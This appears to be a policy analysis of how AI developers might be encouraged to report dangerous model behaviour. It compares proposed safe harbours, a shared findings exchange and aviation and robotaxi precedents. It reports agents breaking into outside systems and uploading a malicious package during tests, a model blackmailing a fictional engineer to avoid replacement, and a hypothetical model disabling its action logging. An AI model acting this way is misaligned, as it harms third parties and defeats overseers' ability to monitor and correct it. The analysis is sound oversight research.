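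Exchanging information is less useful to the developer with the most advanced models, because it will often be the first to see a new problem. For example, when OpenAI's staff noticed agents leaving notes in the package server, a warning would have been more useful to other developers than to OpenAI. Membership might still benefit the leading developer over several years, since no company will be the first to find every problem.

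In the compulsory version, Kolt and colleagues would add a safe harbour from liability "arising from participation in the reporting framework", which lawmakers could model on environmental and financial regulation. Read narrowly, this would prevent anyone from suing a developer for filing a report, for instance because it revealed a business partner's secrets. Read broadly, it would prevent anyone from using the report to hold the developer liable for the event it described. Only the broad reading would give much protection to a developer whose agents had broken into another company.

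The proposal also doesn't say what conditions a developer would have to meet or what would make it lose the protection. It does recommend penalties for negligent or deliberate misreporting, and suggests that approved auditors could help detect it.

### Protection linked to audits

Brundage and colleagues come closer to stating terms, but they recommend safe harbours for researchers and auditors, and the conditions apply to the auditor. They also want the protection to avoid a "liability gap", in which nobody is responsible for a harm. A developer that an auditor caught hiding an escaped agent would not earn leniency under this recommendation.

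An audit would bring the developer mostly commercial benefits. The paper recommends that governments write audits into their purchasing rules and require explicit insurance for AI risks, so a developer with a clean audit could find it easier to win contracts. A developer with something alarming to disclose may not get a clean audit, and so may miss out on this reward.

Lawmakers could connect the two ideas by borrowing from the EPA and offering the largest penalty reductions to developers that hired an independent auditor, gave the auditor full access and promptly reported what the audit found. A developer that restricted the auditor's access would lose the extra credit, even if it later reported the same event. This would reward developers for looking for dangerous behaviour as well as reporting it, but the reduction would matter only to developers that faced a penalty.

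### Reporting to a government hub

The US government has begun to design a central place for developers to send reports. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) revealed in September that the administration's framework for advanced models had no process for companies to publicly report real-world incidents that models caused before release. In October, a new White House task force called the Super Intelligence Force told developers they must disclose incidents immediately. According to Hoefer, it put Emil Michael, a senior Pentagon official, in charge of designing a process for labs to report breaches, hacks and other incidents to federal officials.

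*White House Urges Easing Liability to Encourage AI Disclosure* (Eastland, 2026) reports that on 12 November task force officials urged agencies to limit regulatory liability for the next 12 months, and possibly longer, so that AI companies would report critical incidents. The officials thought existing standards for acting on cyber incidents might be outdated and might discourage companies from sharing information.

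This may be the nearest thing to a disclosure bargain that the US government has proposed for AI, but the account comes from one unnamed official. EconoTimes' *AI Task Force Weighs Reporting* (2026), which relies on Reuters, describes the same meeting as a discussion of how to get operators in banking, energy and emergency services to report AI-powered attacks. Those operators would be victims, and leniency for victims is much less controversial. The meeting may well have covered both.

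Even on the more generous account, a careful lawyer would hesitate to rely on the recommendation. It doesn't bind the agencies, and nobody has published what a developer must do to earn the relief or what would forfeit it. It covers only regulators, so states and private plaintiffs could still take action. The relief would also last only twelve months. If an investigation into a model took about as long as the average foreign bribery case, which takes 39 months, the relief could expire more than two years before the investigation ended. The same task force had threatened developers with unspecified consequences only a month earlier, so the government could change its position again.

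GovAI recommends that policymakers pilot safe harbours to encourage early and candid reports. A pilot makes sense because there is little evidence about what developers would do. An authority could offer the protection for one kind of event, such as escapes that harm nobody, and compare how many reports it received, and how quickly, with those for other events. With only a handful of developers, it would take years to learn much from the numbers, but even a few reports of events the authority had not known about would be informative.

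Some of the brief's other recommendations would make the safe harbour more useful. It calls for more reliable ways to trace an agent to whoever is running it. If Hugging Face had been able to identify the operator from its log, it would not have needed OpenAI to come forward. Better tracing raises the chance of detecting behaviour that reaches outside the developer's systems, but not behaviour that stays inside them. The brief also recommends independent investigations of sufficiently serious incidents and near misses, and rules on what data developers must preserve.

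### Sharing among developers

The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, published *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) on 12 May, the same day an OpenAI agent left its first note in the package server. Six of the forum's members (Anthropic, Amazon, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) share safety information with one another under a voluntary agreement from March 2025.

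The agreement covers exploitable flaws, threats such as attempts to steal a model, and capabilities that could cause large-scale harm, including autonomy. Companies that receive information may use it only for nine listed purposes, all related to safety or security. A member therefore gets information from the others and some assurance that they will not exploit its own, but no reduction in any penalty. The forum reports that the first year led to concrete improvements at member companies, but it describes none of them, so outsiders can't judge how much candour the agreement has produced.

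The brief argues for keeping formal reports to government separate from this kind of sharing. It would reserve formal reports for events that meet precise thresholds, and it considers voluntary channels generally better suited to near misses and early warning signs. GovAI recommends the opposite, that developers should have to report near misses. Under the forum's approach, OpenAI would probably have told five competitors about the activity its team noticed in late May, if it told anyone, and would not have told any authority.

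The Frontier Model Forum also warns that companies will share less if taking part exposes them to a duty to report. That is a fair concern if sharing itself triggers the duty, since a developer should not be worse off for warning its rivals. But the event should trigger the duty, whether or not the developer has shared it. If sharing exempted an event, a company could satisfy the law by telling a few competitors, which all have the same interest in keeping reporting duties narrow.

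### The SAFE draft

A different group of companies has drafted more detailed rules. The Linux Foundation's *Proposing the SAFE Working Group* (2026) introduced the draft on 4 August, two weeks after OpenAI identified itself as the source of the Hugging Face breach. SAFE stands for Shared AI Findings Exchange. Hugging Face helped write the draft, together with Cisco, CrowdStrike, Nvidia, Red Hat and other members of the Open Secure AI Alliance, which by then included more than 120 organizations.

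Members would report to the exchange, and government agencies could take part only as "non-controlling observers". Axios' *Tech companies propose tracking rogue AI agents* (2026) lists what they would have to report:

- an AI system getting into or exploiting someone else's system without authorization
- a breach of confidential information
- an agent continuing to probe a live target after its operator suspects that the activity is unauthorized
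- certain near misses

Under the draft, "Intent does not determine whether an event is reportable." A developer also could not excuse itself by showing that its model believed the target was a simulation. Both rules avoid the need to work out what the model was trying to do, which makes deception an awkward test in the state laws.

The table applies the draft's deadlines to the Hugging Face breach, assuming they all run from 20 July, when OpenAI's staff traced the attack to its models.

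| What a member must do | Time allowed | Date in this case |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Notify the affected organization | As soon as possible | 20 July or soon after |
| Notify customers whose data may be exposed | 72 hours | 23 July |
| Send the exchange a confidential report | 4 business days | 24 July |
| Publish a preliminary account, where appropriate | 30 days | 19 August |
| Report on repairs | 90 days | 18 October |

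The preliminary account could easily come later than 19 August. Cybersecurity Dive notes that publication is "subject to security, legal and investigative constraints", and a company facing a lawsuit nearly always has a legal reason to wait.

Members would also preserve the prompts and each agent's action records, permissions and credentials. The exchange would look for failures that recur across companies and recommend fixes. These recommendations would be members' main benefit, as the draft offers no legal protection.

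TinyFish, a company that builds web agents, focuses on that gap in its critique *flight recorders without immunity*. It quotes the draft's statement that "regulators and affected parties retain their legal rights", and points out that a plaintiff's lawyer could demand the records that members had preserved to help everyone learn. A company that joined would therefore hold better evidence against itself than one that stayed out.

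That would help victims but would also give companies a reason not to join, since SAFE is voluntary. If the law required all developers to keep the same records, joining would not put a company at a legal disadvantage.

TinyFish is less fair in saying that SAFE has no independent body to hold the data. The Linux Foundation's announcement proposes independent governance and neutral operation, although neither is in place yet. TinyFish also describes the waiver for pilots as statutory, but it is an FAA policy, supported by a regulation that stops the agency from using the reports to punish people, so protecting pilots did not require Congress to act.

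### Where the aviation comparison fails

Justin Boitano of Nvidia, a supporter of SAFE, told Axios that it is modelled on NASA's reporting system for pilots. He also compared the harness, the software through which an agent acts, to a flight recorder. These comparisons conflate two separate parts of aviation safety. NASA's system depends on people describing their own mistakes and excludes accidents, which is when flight recorders matter most.

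The National Transportation Safety Board, an independent agency, investigates aviation accidents. It can demand evidence but cannot punish anyone. Federal law bars plaintiffs from using the board's accident report in a suit for damages, but they can generally use its investigators' factual findings. Because of the board, aviation does not have to rely on voluntary reports for its worst events. AI has no equivalent, so a voluntary exchange would have to cover both small mistakes and disasters.

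Aviation and AI also differ in who reports. Removing names from reports works with hundreds of thousands of pilots, but not with only a few frontier developers. A pilot fears losing a licence, which the FAA can promise not to take away, whereas an engineer at an AI company has no licence and mostly fears the employer. A NASA-style channel for individual engineers could still be valuable, but it would have to protect them from dismissal, which a waiver of government penalties does not do.

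An AI developer is more like an airline or an aircraft manufacturer than a pilot, and the FAA runs a separate voluntary disclosure programme for companies. The company must report an inadvertent violation immediately, before the FAA learns of it, stop the conduct and agree on a lasting fix. The FAA then normally closes the case with a letter and no fine. AI proposals would do better to borrow from this programme than from the pilots' system, because it is much closer to a disclosure bargain. However, it works because the FAA certifies these companies, inspects them and has detailed rules for them to break, and most dangerous model behaviour is not subject to any such oversight or rules.

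Aviation reports are also numerous and mostly about familiar mistakes, such as flying at the wrong altitude. If one report in 10,000 revealed a particular hidden fault, NASA would receive about ten examples a year. An AI exchange that received 200 reports a year would get one every 50 years on average. Minor misbehaviour by agents might be common enough to give better statistics. But developers replace their models every few months, whereas aircraft types stay in service for decades, and a pattern found in one model may not hold for the next.

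Finally, a pilot's report seldom stops the airline from flying the same aircraft the next day. A developer may have only one or two leading models, and its report could delay the one it is about to sell. The pilots' waiver removes nearly everything a pilot has to fear from reporting, but a similar waiver would not protect a developer from that delay, which is its largest cost.

SAFE's defenders reply that companies will share anyway. The alliance is relying on the habits of cybersecurity, where firms routinely exchange threat information without special immunity. Julien Soriano, also of Nvidia, told Axios that there had been "very little pushback" and that people wanted to join. The argument has some merit, because security teams do share, in part for the warnings they get in return, and the Frontier Model Forum's members were already exchanging information before the breach.

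But security teams mostly describe attacks on their own companies, which is less risky than describing how their company's own agent attacked someone else. The companies that didn't push back also had less to disclose. Cybersecurity Dive noted in August that OpenAI and Anthropic, whose models had broken into other companies, did not belong to the alliance.

### How the proposals compare

The scores below are judgements about what each scheme would provide if it worked as described. The first two rows show the older schemes for comparison.

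| Scheme or proposal | Real chance of discovery | Authority able to grant leniency | Clear list of events | Protection from lawsuits |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Pilots' reports to NASA | Yes, for many violations | Yes, the FAA | Yes | Partly, by removing names |
| EPA audit policy | Partly, through inspections | Yes, for federal penalties | Yes | No |
| Safe harbour for taking part (2024) | Partly, if auditors check reports | Partly; a new law would have to create one | Partly; the categories are broad | Partly; the scope is unclear |
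| Safe harbour for audits (January 2026) | Partly, through audits | No | No | No, except for auditing itself |
| Frontier Model Forum's brief and agreement (May 2026) | No | No | Partly | No |
| SAFE draft (August 2026) | No; members report on themselves | No | Yes, apart from near misses | No |
| GovAI's pilot safe harbours (September 2026) | Partly, through tracing and investigations | Partly; the terms are still open | Partly; near misses and internal use count | Partly; the terms are still open |
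| White House liability relief (November 2026) | No | Partly; not binding, and for 12 months | No | No |

Protection from lawsuits is the element most often missing. Four of the six AI proposals give developers none, and the other two do not specify its extent, though both use the term "safe harbour". The AI Incident Reporting Act is the exception among current ideas because it includes detailed use protection, while the RISE Act offers immunity without requiring incident reports. An authority that can grant leniency is almost as rare, as three of the six proposals have none and the other three only outline one.

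## What have AI developers disclosed so far, and what followed?

Between 21 July and 18 September 2026, four AI developers acknowledged that their models had broken into other organizations' systems, although no authority was offering credit for disclosing dangerous behaviour at the time. What led each developer to disclose gives some idea of how much incentive an offer of credit would have to add.

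| Date in 2026 | Who made it public | What they disclosed | What prompted it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 21 July | OpenAI | Its models had broken into Hugging Face | The victim had announced the attack five days earlier |
| 28 July | OpenAI | The models had also entered accounts on other services | OpenAI's own review, under public pressure |
| 30 July | Anthropic | Three break-ins | OpenAI's announcement |
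| 4 August | UK AI Security Institute | Unauthorized actions by an Anthropic model | The institute's own test |
| 5 August | Meta | One break-in | A news report |
| Late August | OpenAI | A technical report, including the warning signs of May | A promise it had made in July |
| 9 September | Anthropic | A fourth break-in | Preparing records for an outside evaluator |
| 18 September | Google | Three break-ins | A newspaper's questions |

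No law is known to have required any of these announcements. OpenAI separately notified the EU's AI Office, but its public announcement was voluntary.

### From one victim to four developers

OpenAI had little chance of keeping the Hugging Face breach quiet, because Hugging Face had already disclosed it publicly (The Record, *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*). OpenAI had more control over how much detail it gave, and its first statement left a lot out. Within three days, *AI executives demand OpenAI release more details* (Forlini, 2026) reported growing calls for a fuller account. Helen Toner, who runs a technology policy centre at Georgetown University, wanted "far more details" so that others could learn from the case.

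The pressure seems to have worked. Hugging Face published a 23-page report in late July, and Fortune (2026) noted that OpenAI added seven bullet points to its own statement alongside it. In one of them, OpenAI said for the first time that its models had used login details exposed on the internet to enter four accounts on four other services during the attack, and a few more accounts in other tests. The technical report followed in August and, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), revealed that agents had also gained administrator-level access to part of OpenAI's own cloud infrastructure. Only OpenAI could have reported this, because Hugging Face's logs could not have shown it.

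Anthropic's disclosure began as a reaction to OpenAI's. According to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), staff started going through 141,006 test runs on 23 July, two days after OpenAI's statement, and stopped all hacking tests the same day. By 24 July they had found three break-ins. They notified the three victims and Irregular, the outside company that had built the tests, on 27 July, and published their account on 30 July. Anthropic calls the review proactive, which is fair in that nobody had accused it of anything, but the earliest break-in dated from April and the records that revealed it had been available since then.

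Neither Anthropic nor Irregular had known that the tests were connected to the internet. *One vendor, four AI labs, one issue, seven weeks apart* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Irregular then told other developers in late July that their models had got out the same way. The news of Meta's and Google's break-ins therefore probably came out because a security team at Hugging Face noticed the attack, which led to OpenAI's statement and then to Anthropic's search. If that team had missed the attack, all of these incidents might still be unknown.

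Meta confirmed its model's break-in on 5 August, after the news site The Information had reported it. ABC7 San Francisco's *Meta says AI model hacked into another company's systems during cybersecurity testing* (2026) quotes a spokesperson as saying that the Muse Spark model had exploited a security flaw at another company. The Information also reported that the model had changed the victim's internal system. Meta had probably known for little more than a week, so it may have been planning an announcement. Still, because the press reported it first, Meta's case is an exception to Freedman and Hadfield's claim, made on 8 August, that the public knew about the incidents at OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta only because the companies had chosen to disclose them.

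Google took the longest to disclose an incident. In May, its Gemini models entered three companies' systems during an exercise in which a model tries to retrieve a piece of information from a practice target. Kerns (2026), in *Gemini hacked multiple companies in cybersecurity test gone awry*, explains that Irregular had given the fictional target the name of a real company. The models found login details for two companies in public software repositories and guessed the password of a third. Senjo M R (2026), in *Google Gemini hacked three companies in first known AI 'breakout'*, reports that Google said nothing publicly until The Wall Street Journal asked about the incident, about seven weeks after Google learned of it.

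The Irish Times' *Google says its Gemini AI model hacked three other companies* (2026) reports that Google felt the break-ins did not require public disclosure. Heather Adkins, a Google vice president, said that "the model acted appropriately" because in each case it stopped once it identified the target as real, and it took nothing. Google also compared the episode to a bug bounty programme, in which a company invites outsiders to look for flaws in its systems, but none of the hacked companies had invited Gemini to do so.

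The argument that the model stopped is better, but Anthropic's later work weakens it. One of Anthropic's models broke off an attack when it recognized that its target was real. When researchers reran that episode from different points, the model usually kept attacking, so they concluded that the stop may have been luck. Google may have better evidence about Gemini, but if a developer stays silent because its model stopped once, outsiders can't check whether the model would stop again.

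Constantin argues that these events are better evidence of one supplier's carelessness than of models slipping out of control. Irregular does say that the breaches at all four developers were part of the same issue. But the supplier's carelessness can't fully explain OpenAI's case, because OpenAI's models reached Hugging Face by exploiting a flaw in a test that OpenAI ran itself. It is a fair account of how the other developers' models got online, but it doesn't explain what they did once they were there.

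### Why Anthropic's count went from three to four

Anthropic published *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* on 9 September. It covers the three break-ins from July and an earlier one in January 2026, when an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into outside systems after being unable to abort its task. The July review, which relied on an AI agent to search the records, missed a set of test runs with internet access. Staff found them in August while assembling records for METR, which had agreed to investigate.

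Anthropic then searched about 481 million records. A first filter picked out 9.2 million with signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed those. The search found the same four incidents and nothing else as serious.

Neither count includes the case that the UK AI Security Institute reported on 4 August, which brings the total to five. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) says that the institute deliberately gave Claude Mythos 5 internet access for a hacking test, and that the model took a series of unauthorized actions online.

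Anthropic's staff found the fourth break-in because they were preparing records for METR to read. That is encouraging for anyone who hopes that outside evaluators will expose hidden incidents, since the review helped expose this one without METR having to find it.

In its September assessment, Anthropic also corrected its July explanation. In July, it had described the break-ins as closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure because, it said, the models believed they were in a simulation. It now concluded that the models had been biased towards that belief despite considerable evidence against it, and had been reckless in pursuing their tasks. It conceded that it should not have made such strong claims about what a model believed based on what the model said.

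The worst case involved Mythos 5, which uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the public repository for Python software. Fifteen real systems installed the package in about an hour. When Anthropic simulated the situation, Mythos 5 did something severely harmful in roughly 80% of runs, compared with about 30% for two newer models.

A company interested only in its reputation would not have corrected the July explanation. The correction also shows why an authority should be wary of a developer's first account, even an honest one. Anthropic published its first account a week after it began looking and got the most important question wrong. A credit scheme could accept a short early report like this one and make the credit depend on the developer correcting it later.

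### Reports that come with new models

Developers also disclose troubling results without a scandal to prompt them. Most frontier developers publish a system card or model card with a new model, and some include alarming findings. Anthropic's 2025 card for Claude Opus 4 reported that the model usually tried to blackmail a fictional engineer who was about to replace it. Later cards described Claude Fable 5 reasoning its way into price-fixing in a simulated business after calling the practice unethical, and Claude Mythos Preview searching a computer's running programs for login details.

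A system card is good evidence that developers will publish findings that do them little harm, even without a bargain, but much weaker evidence that they would publish findings that might seriously harm them. These findings come from tests with no outside victim, and because the engineer was fictional, nobody can sue. The developer also chooses which tests to describe and how to describe them, and it publishes the results when it has already decided to release the model.

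Developers are even more comfortable disclosing incidents when someone else is to blame. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) presents case studies from seven areas, including cyberattacks, fraud and surveillance, in which outsiders tried to misuse Claude between December 2025 and August 2026. Such reports are useful to other companies and to the police, but in all of them the developer is the one that stopped the wrongdoing.

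Developers sometimes publish even routine documents, such as model cards, late or not at all. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025 and published its model card about three weeks later. xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, launched Grok 4 in July 2025 and published its card in August. OpenAI published none for GPT-4.1, saying it was not a frontier model.

More recent disputes turn on whether a developer's own rules required a document. Gallagher, in *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, sets out several cases on behalf of the Midas Project, a group that campaigns for tighter control of AI companies:

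- In February 2026, Google updated Gemini 3's "Deep Think" mode, and its score on a reasoning test was 84.6%, compared with 31.1% for Gemini 3 Pro. Google said that the older model's evaluations applied, and later that it had done further tests. A week afterwards it released Gemini 3.1 Pro with a separate model card, which suggested to Gallagher that the updated mode had been running on the new model all along.
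- OpenAI's report on GPT-5.3-Codex, also from February, announced that it was activating the safeguards its framework required. On page 29 it acknowledged that the measures might not appear to meet the required standard. OpenAI said the framework's wording was ambiguous, which two outside critics disputed.
- xAI's August 2025 framework ruled out releasing any model that lied more than half the time on a particular test. A week later the company released a coding model that scored 71.9%, and argued that the limit did not apply to a model designed for coding.

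Gallagher's account is deliberately one-sided, but the episodes show a pattern. Critics could object in the OpenAI and xAI cases because the developer had published the awkward passage or had set itself a clear limit. Google was harder to criticise because there was no document to quote. Companies can wrongly conclude from this that they should publish less. Gallagher notes that Anthropic wrote a separate, thinner framework to satisfy SB 53 and kept its detailed promises in a document that isn't legally binding.

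SB 53 has made some of this documentation compulsory since the start of 2026. Frontier developers must publish a report when they deploy a new or substantially modified frontier model. Whether an update counts as a substantial modification, as in the Deep Think case, is therefore now a legal question.

### Investigations, criticism and a call for stricter law

The FTC has taken the most significant action so far against more than one of these developers. In mid-October it confirmed that it had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI over possible violations of consumer protection law. CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* (2026) reported that the agency wanted documents on safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies. Axios' *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe* (2026) reported that later that month the agency demanded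 testimony from Anthropic executives and said people at other AI companies had received similar demands. Anthropic said the investigation could bring significant costs and changes to how it designs its models.

The investigation clearly covers the incidents, but the disclosures may not have caused it. The FTC began work in the summer, which could mean before or after 21 July. Its interest in privacy policies also suggests a broader inquiry into what AI companies tell their customers. The disclosures most likely gave the agency a reason to ask about the incidents, whether or not it was already asking about other things. The difference hardly matters to a developer deciding whether to report, because its lawyers will see that two companies described their break-ins in detail and that both then received subpoenas.

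OpenAI has attracted the widest response. Besides the FTC, it has faced the Senate investigation, the Delaware subpoena, the lawsuit and the European inquiry described earlier. Claims Journal's *Meta AI Model Hacks Another Company During Testing* (2026), carrying a Reuters report, adds that a group of Republican state attorneys general asked OpenAI to preserve potentially relevant documents. This looks like the extra scrutiny that Arnold and Llerena warned candid companies would face. But OpenAI's breach was also the most serious of the incidents, and its victim had made the attack public, so investigators would probably have acted whatever OpenAI said.

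The disclosures did less to prompt new legislation than the dates suggest. The AI Incident Reporting Act came before all of them, and the drafters of the FRONTIER Act had probably started work some time before OpenAI's statement. But the incidents gave supporters a better argument, which Freedman and Hadfield used to support the FRONTIER Act.

OpenAI also came to support a stricter law in California. *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws* (Chen, 2026) reported on 22 August that the company thought SB 53 should "be amended to expand safeguards". The change of mind may have been sincere, but it was also in OpenAI's interest, because the company had already suffered most of the harm from disclosure and a broader duty would make its competitors face it too. At that point Google had known about its own break-ins for about three weeks and had not told the public.

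There is very little evidence of commercial damage. Holloway (2026), in *Google's Gemini AI Hack Leaves GOOG Shares Unmoved*, found no reaction in the share price of Alphabet, Google's parent company. But he was writing on the Saturday after the news broke, when investors had had less than a full trading day to respond, and Alphabet earns most of its money from advertising. Anthropic was still privately held, so it had no public share price. OpenAI said that its new security controls were slowing its research, but it would have needed better controls after the breach even if it had kept the breach secret.

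### The limits of one summer's evidence

Nobody offered the developers credit in these cases, so the cases can't show whether credit would have changed how they behaved. Google might have reported to an authority in July if doing so had brought legal protection, or its lawyers might still have concluded that there was nothing to report.

The table also contains fewer independent cases than it appears to. It covers four companies over two months, most of the break-ins came from tests built by a single supplier, and nearly all of the disclosures were prompted by one victim raising the alarm. A developer that would normally stay silent may speak up when its competitors are disclosing incidents and journalists are calling companies across the industry.

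A list of known incidents leaves out any that developers have concealed, so it makes developers look more candid than they may be. For seven weeks, such a list would have shown no break-ins by Google's models. If The Wall Street Journal had not asked, the list might still show none, and Google would look the same as a company with nothing to disclose. Of the four developers, two went public before a journalist reported their incidents and two afterwards. Four developers are too few to estimate how often developers stay silent, but these cases show that they don't always disclose incidents unprompted.

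Not every disclosure followed outside pressure. Anthropic's fourth break-in was eight months old, no victim is known to have complained about it, and Anthropic could probably have left it out. The false tip to the Philadelphia police also came to light because Anthropic found it. A company's first admission does it the most harm, and in both cases Anthropic had already admitted to similar incidents, so one more did it little harm.

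### What happened to Cruise

Nobody has yet caught an AI developer hiding a serious incident from a regulator that could punish it. The closest comparison is Cruise, General Motors' robotaxi company.

On 2 October 2023, a car with a human driver hit a pedestrian in San Francisco and threw her into the path of a driverless Cruise taxi. The taxi struck her and stopped, then tried to pull over and dragged her about 20 feet. Cruise contacted regulators the next day, but its staff did not tell them about the dragging, and its written report to the federal road safety regulator also omitted it. A law firm that Cruise hired to investigate found that more than 100 employees already knew about the dragging when the company contacted regulators.

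California's Department of Motor Vehicles said in its suspension order that it learned of the dragging from another government agency. It received the full video on 13 October and suspended Cruise's driverless permits eleven days later. Cruise maintained that it had shown the department the full video at their first meeting. The later investigation found that employees had tried to play it over a poor internet connection and had not described what it showed.

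| Date | Authority | Action | Sum |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 24 October 2023 | California Department of Motor Vehicles | Suspended Cruise's permits to test and operate cars without a driver | None |
| June 2024 | California Public Utilities Commission | Approved a settlement for withholding information | $112,500 |
| 30 September 2024 | National Highway Traffic Safety Administration | Consent order for incomplete crash reports | $1.5 million |
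| 14 November 2024 | US Attorney for the Northern District of California | Deferred prosecution agreement for filing a false report | $500,000 |

Prosecutors charged Cruise with providing a false record to influence a federal investigation, and Cruise admitted the conduct. Under the deferred prosecution agreement, prosecutors agreed to drop the charge after three years if the company kept to the terms.

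The three payments add up to about $2.1 million, a trivial sum for a business on which General Motors had spent more than $10 billion. The suspension hurt Cruise much more. Within days, Cruise took its driverless cars off the road nationwide, and its chief executive resigned in November. General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi business in December 2024, citing the cost of expansion and growing competition. The concealment was therefore probably not the only reason, but Cruise had lost a year while its main rival kept growing.

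Cruise was much easier to catch than an AI developer would be. A woman was injured, there was a video, and several agencies had a reason to share information. Federal rules already required companies to report crashes involving automated vehicles, so Cruise could not argue, as Google did, that the event didn't call for disclosure. Most importantly, Cruise needed a permit to operate in California, which the state could revoke without proving a crime, whereas no frontier developer needs a permit to train a model or use it internally.

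The case also shows the risk of protecting reports too strongly. Cruise filed its report on time but committed an offence by leaving information out, and prosecutors needed the report itself to prove it. The AI Incident Reporting Act's bar on using reports as evidence could block a similar case.

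## Would a developer disclose behaviour that threatens a product launch?

Cruise hid the worst part of an accident to protect a service it was already running. A frontier developer would probably have to decide whether to disclose at an earlier stage, when it has a finished model, a launch date and a bad test result that only its own staff have seen.

### Three weeks before a launch

Suppose a developer plans to release a model in three weeks. A tester gives the model 400 long programming tasks, and in six of them it switches off the software that records its actions and carries on working. Nothing leaves the test environment. If Congress passed the AI Incident Reporting Act (H.R. 9477), the developer would have to report this within seven days as an attempt to evade oversight, because nobody designed the tasks to provoke it. Current state laws probably wouldn't require a report.

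On the first day, perhaps three people know about the behaviour. The tester tells a team leader, who asks an engineer to rule out a fault in the recording software. By the end of the week, the news has reached the lawyers and the people who train the model, secure it and write its system card. That could be 20 people, most of whom have been working towards the launch for months.

The staff who understand the finding best can recommend a delay, but the chief executive and a few colleagues usually decide. At Anthropic, those leaders have unusual freedom to put safety first. According to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), which it filed to sell shares to the public, the company must balance its shareholders' financial interests against the responsible development of AI and the interests of people its conduct affects. A trust whose members have no financial stake elects most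 of the board, and the founders control 50.1% of the votes on most other matters. Outside shareholders therefore couldn't easily remove the leaders for accepting a costly delay. But the duty to balance these interests doesn't require the company to tell an authority about a finding, and the trustees can act on one only if somebody tells them.

### What a delay could cost

The worked example assumed that a delayed launch would cost the developer $100 million, which is probably too low for the largest developers. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, puts Anthropic's revenue for the third quarter of 2026 at $16.8 billion, or about $183 million a day. If a new model increased those sales by 10% and half of the extra revenue were profit, a 30-day delay would cost about $275 million.

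If the penalty for hiding the behaviour were $2 million a day for 180 days, reporting would cost the developer less than silence only when the chance of detection was above 76%. The threshold would fall to about 43% if discovery also cost the developer its launch profit. The earlier rough estimates of the chance that a finding from internal tests would be detected were below 10% without an embedded evaluator and 15% to 40% with one, so the developer would do better to stay silent in either case.

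Some of those sales would only be delayed, which makes the estimate too high. But some customers would move to a rival and stay there, so the developer's losses could outlast the delay. Mowshowitz describes the same quarter as a difficult one for Anthropic, when customers disliked several of its models and an OpenAI model impressed them.

Investors' reactions are harder to predict. When the government made Anthropic withdraw two models in June, *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models* (Kahn, 2026) suggested that the order could make investors less enthusiastic about the company's share sale. After the government relented, FutureSearch's pessimistic estimate of Anthropic's value recovered from about $627 billion towards $720 billion, while its central estimate held near $1.1 trillion. These are one forecaster's figures and not market prices, but they suggest that a short interruption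 matters mostly because investors fear a longer one.

### Can the developer fix it in time?

The cost of reporting depends heavily on whether the developer can fix the problem before release. In the invented case, engineers might move the recording software to a place the model can't reach. A careful developer would do this even without reporting, so the repair time is not a cost of reporting. If the repair takes ten days and an official review takes 14 days over the same period, reporting adds only four days of delay, which would cost about $37 million on the same assumptions. The detection probability needed to make reporting worthwhile then falls to about 10%.

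Moving the software doesn't change the model, though. It may still try to escape supervision in some other way, and the staff may not know why. They could retrain it until it stops misbehaving in the test, but still not know whether it has lost the tendency or only learned to pass. If the developer reported this, officials would ask when the model would be safe, and nobody could tell them. The delay would have no obvious end, and the developer might have to abandon the model.

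Some dangers come from abilities that customers pay for. A model that can find security flaws for a bank can also find them for a thief. The developer can restrict who gets the model or add filters that block suspicious requests, but both reduce sales.

In the first week, the developer often won't know whether it has a simple bug or a problem it can't solve. A seven-day deadline could therefore make it report when the possible launch delay looks longest. A short first report would help if officials agreed that, except in an emergency, they wouldn't act on it until the developer had had time to investigate.

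### The June withdrawal

The US government's order against Anthropic began with a test by Amazon. On 9 June 2026, Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public and Mythos 5 to a small group of partners. They share an underlying model, but Fable 5 has stronger safeguards against misuse in hacking. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) reports that researchers at Amazon, one of Anthropic's largest investors, found a jailbreak, a way around a model's safeguards. Amazon told Anthropic. On 11 June, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, also mentioned the jailbreak during a White House call about something else, and officials encouraged him to tell the Treasury Secretary. Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) adds that at least five other companies also called senior officials.

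The next day, the Commerce Department barred Anthropic from giving either model to any foreign national, including Anthropic's own employees. The company couldn't check its users' nationality, so it withdrew both models from everyone. Commerce lifted the controls on 30 June, and Anthropic restored access on 1 July.

Anthropic's own information probably contributed to the order, though it didn't trigger it. The company had spent two months telling the public that models of this class were dangerously good at hacking. Kahn quotes the security researcher Peter Girnus, who said Anthropic had itself written the legal grounds for the order "and called it a brand." An official told Axios that the administration was not treating other models as national security threats because none surpassed the bar Mythos had set. Anthropic had also told officials that it was giving Mythos to about 50 organizations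 beyond the 111 they had approved. That damaged their trust, according to Washington Post reporting cited by Herrera and Nolan, and the National Security Agency was pushing for emergency export controls before Fable 5 came out.

Advance notice gave Anthropic little protection. A source close to the company told Axios that Anthropic had notified the government of the launch several times and that nobody objected. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), the US government and others also tested Fable 5's safeguards in the weeks before release. Commerce still acted three days after the launch.

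The two sides disagree about whether Anthropic could have avoided the order. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, said that the administration asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to fix the jailbreak or withdraw the model, and that Amodei refused (The Next Web, 2026). A senior official blamed the company's "recklessness" in responding to the problem, according to Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*. A source at Anthropic told Axios that the government gave the company 90 minutes to take the models down and no details of the threat. Both accounts may be partly right, since an official told Axios that the administration had spent hours earlier that day trying to persuade Anthropic to pull the model.

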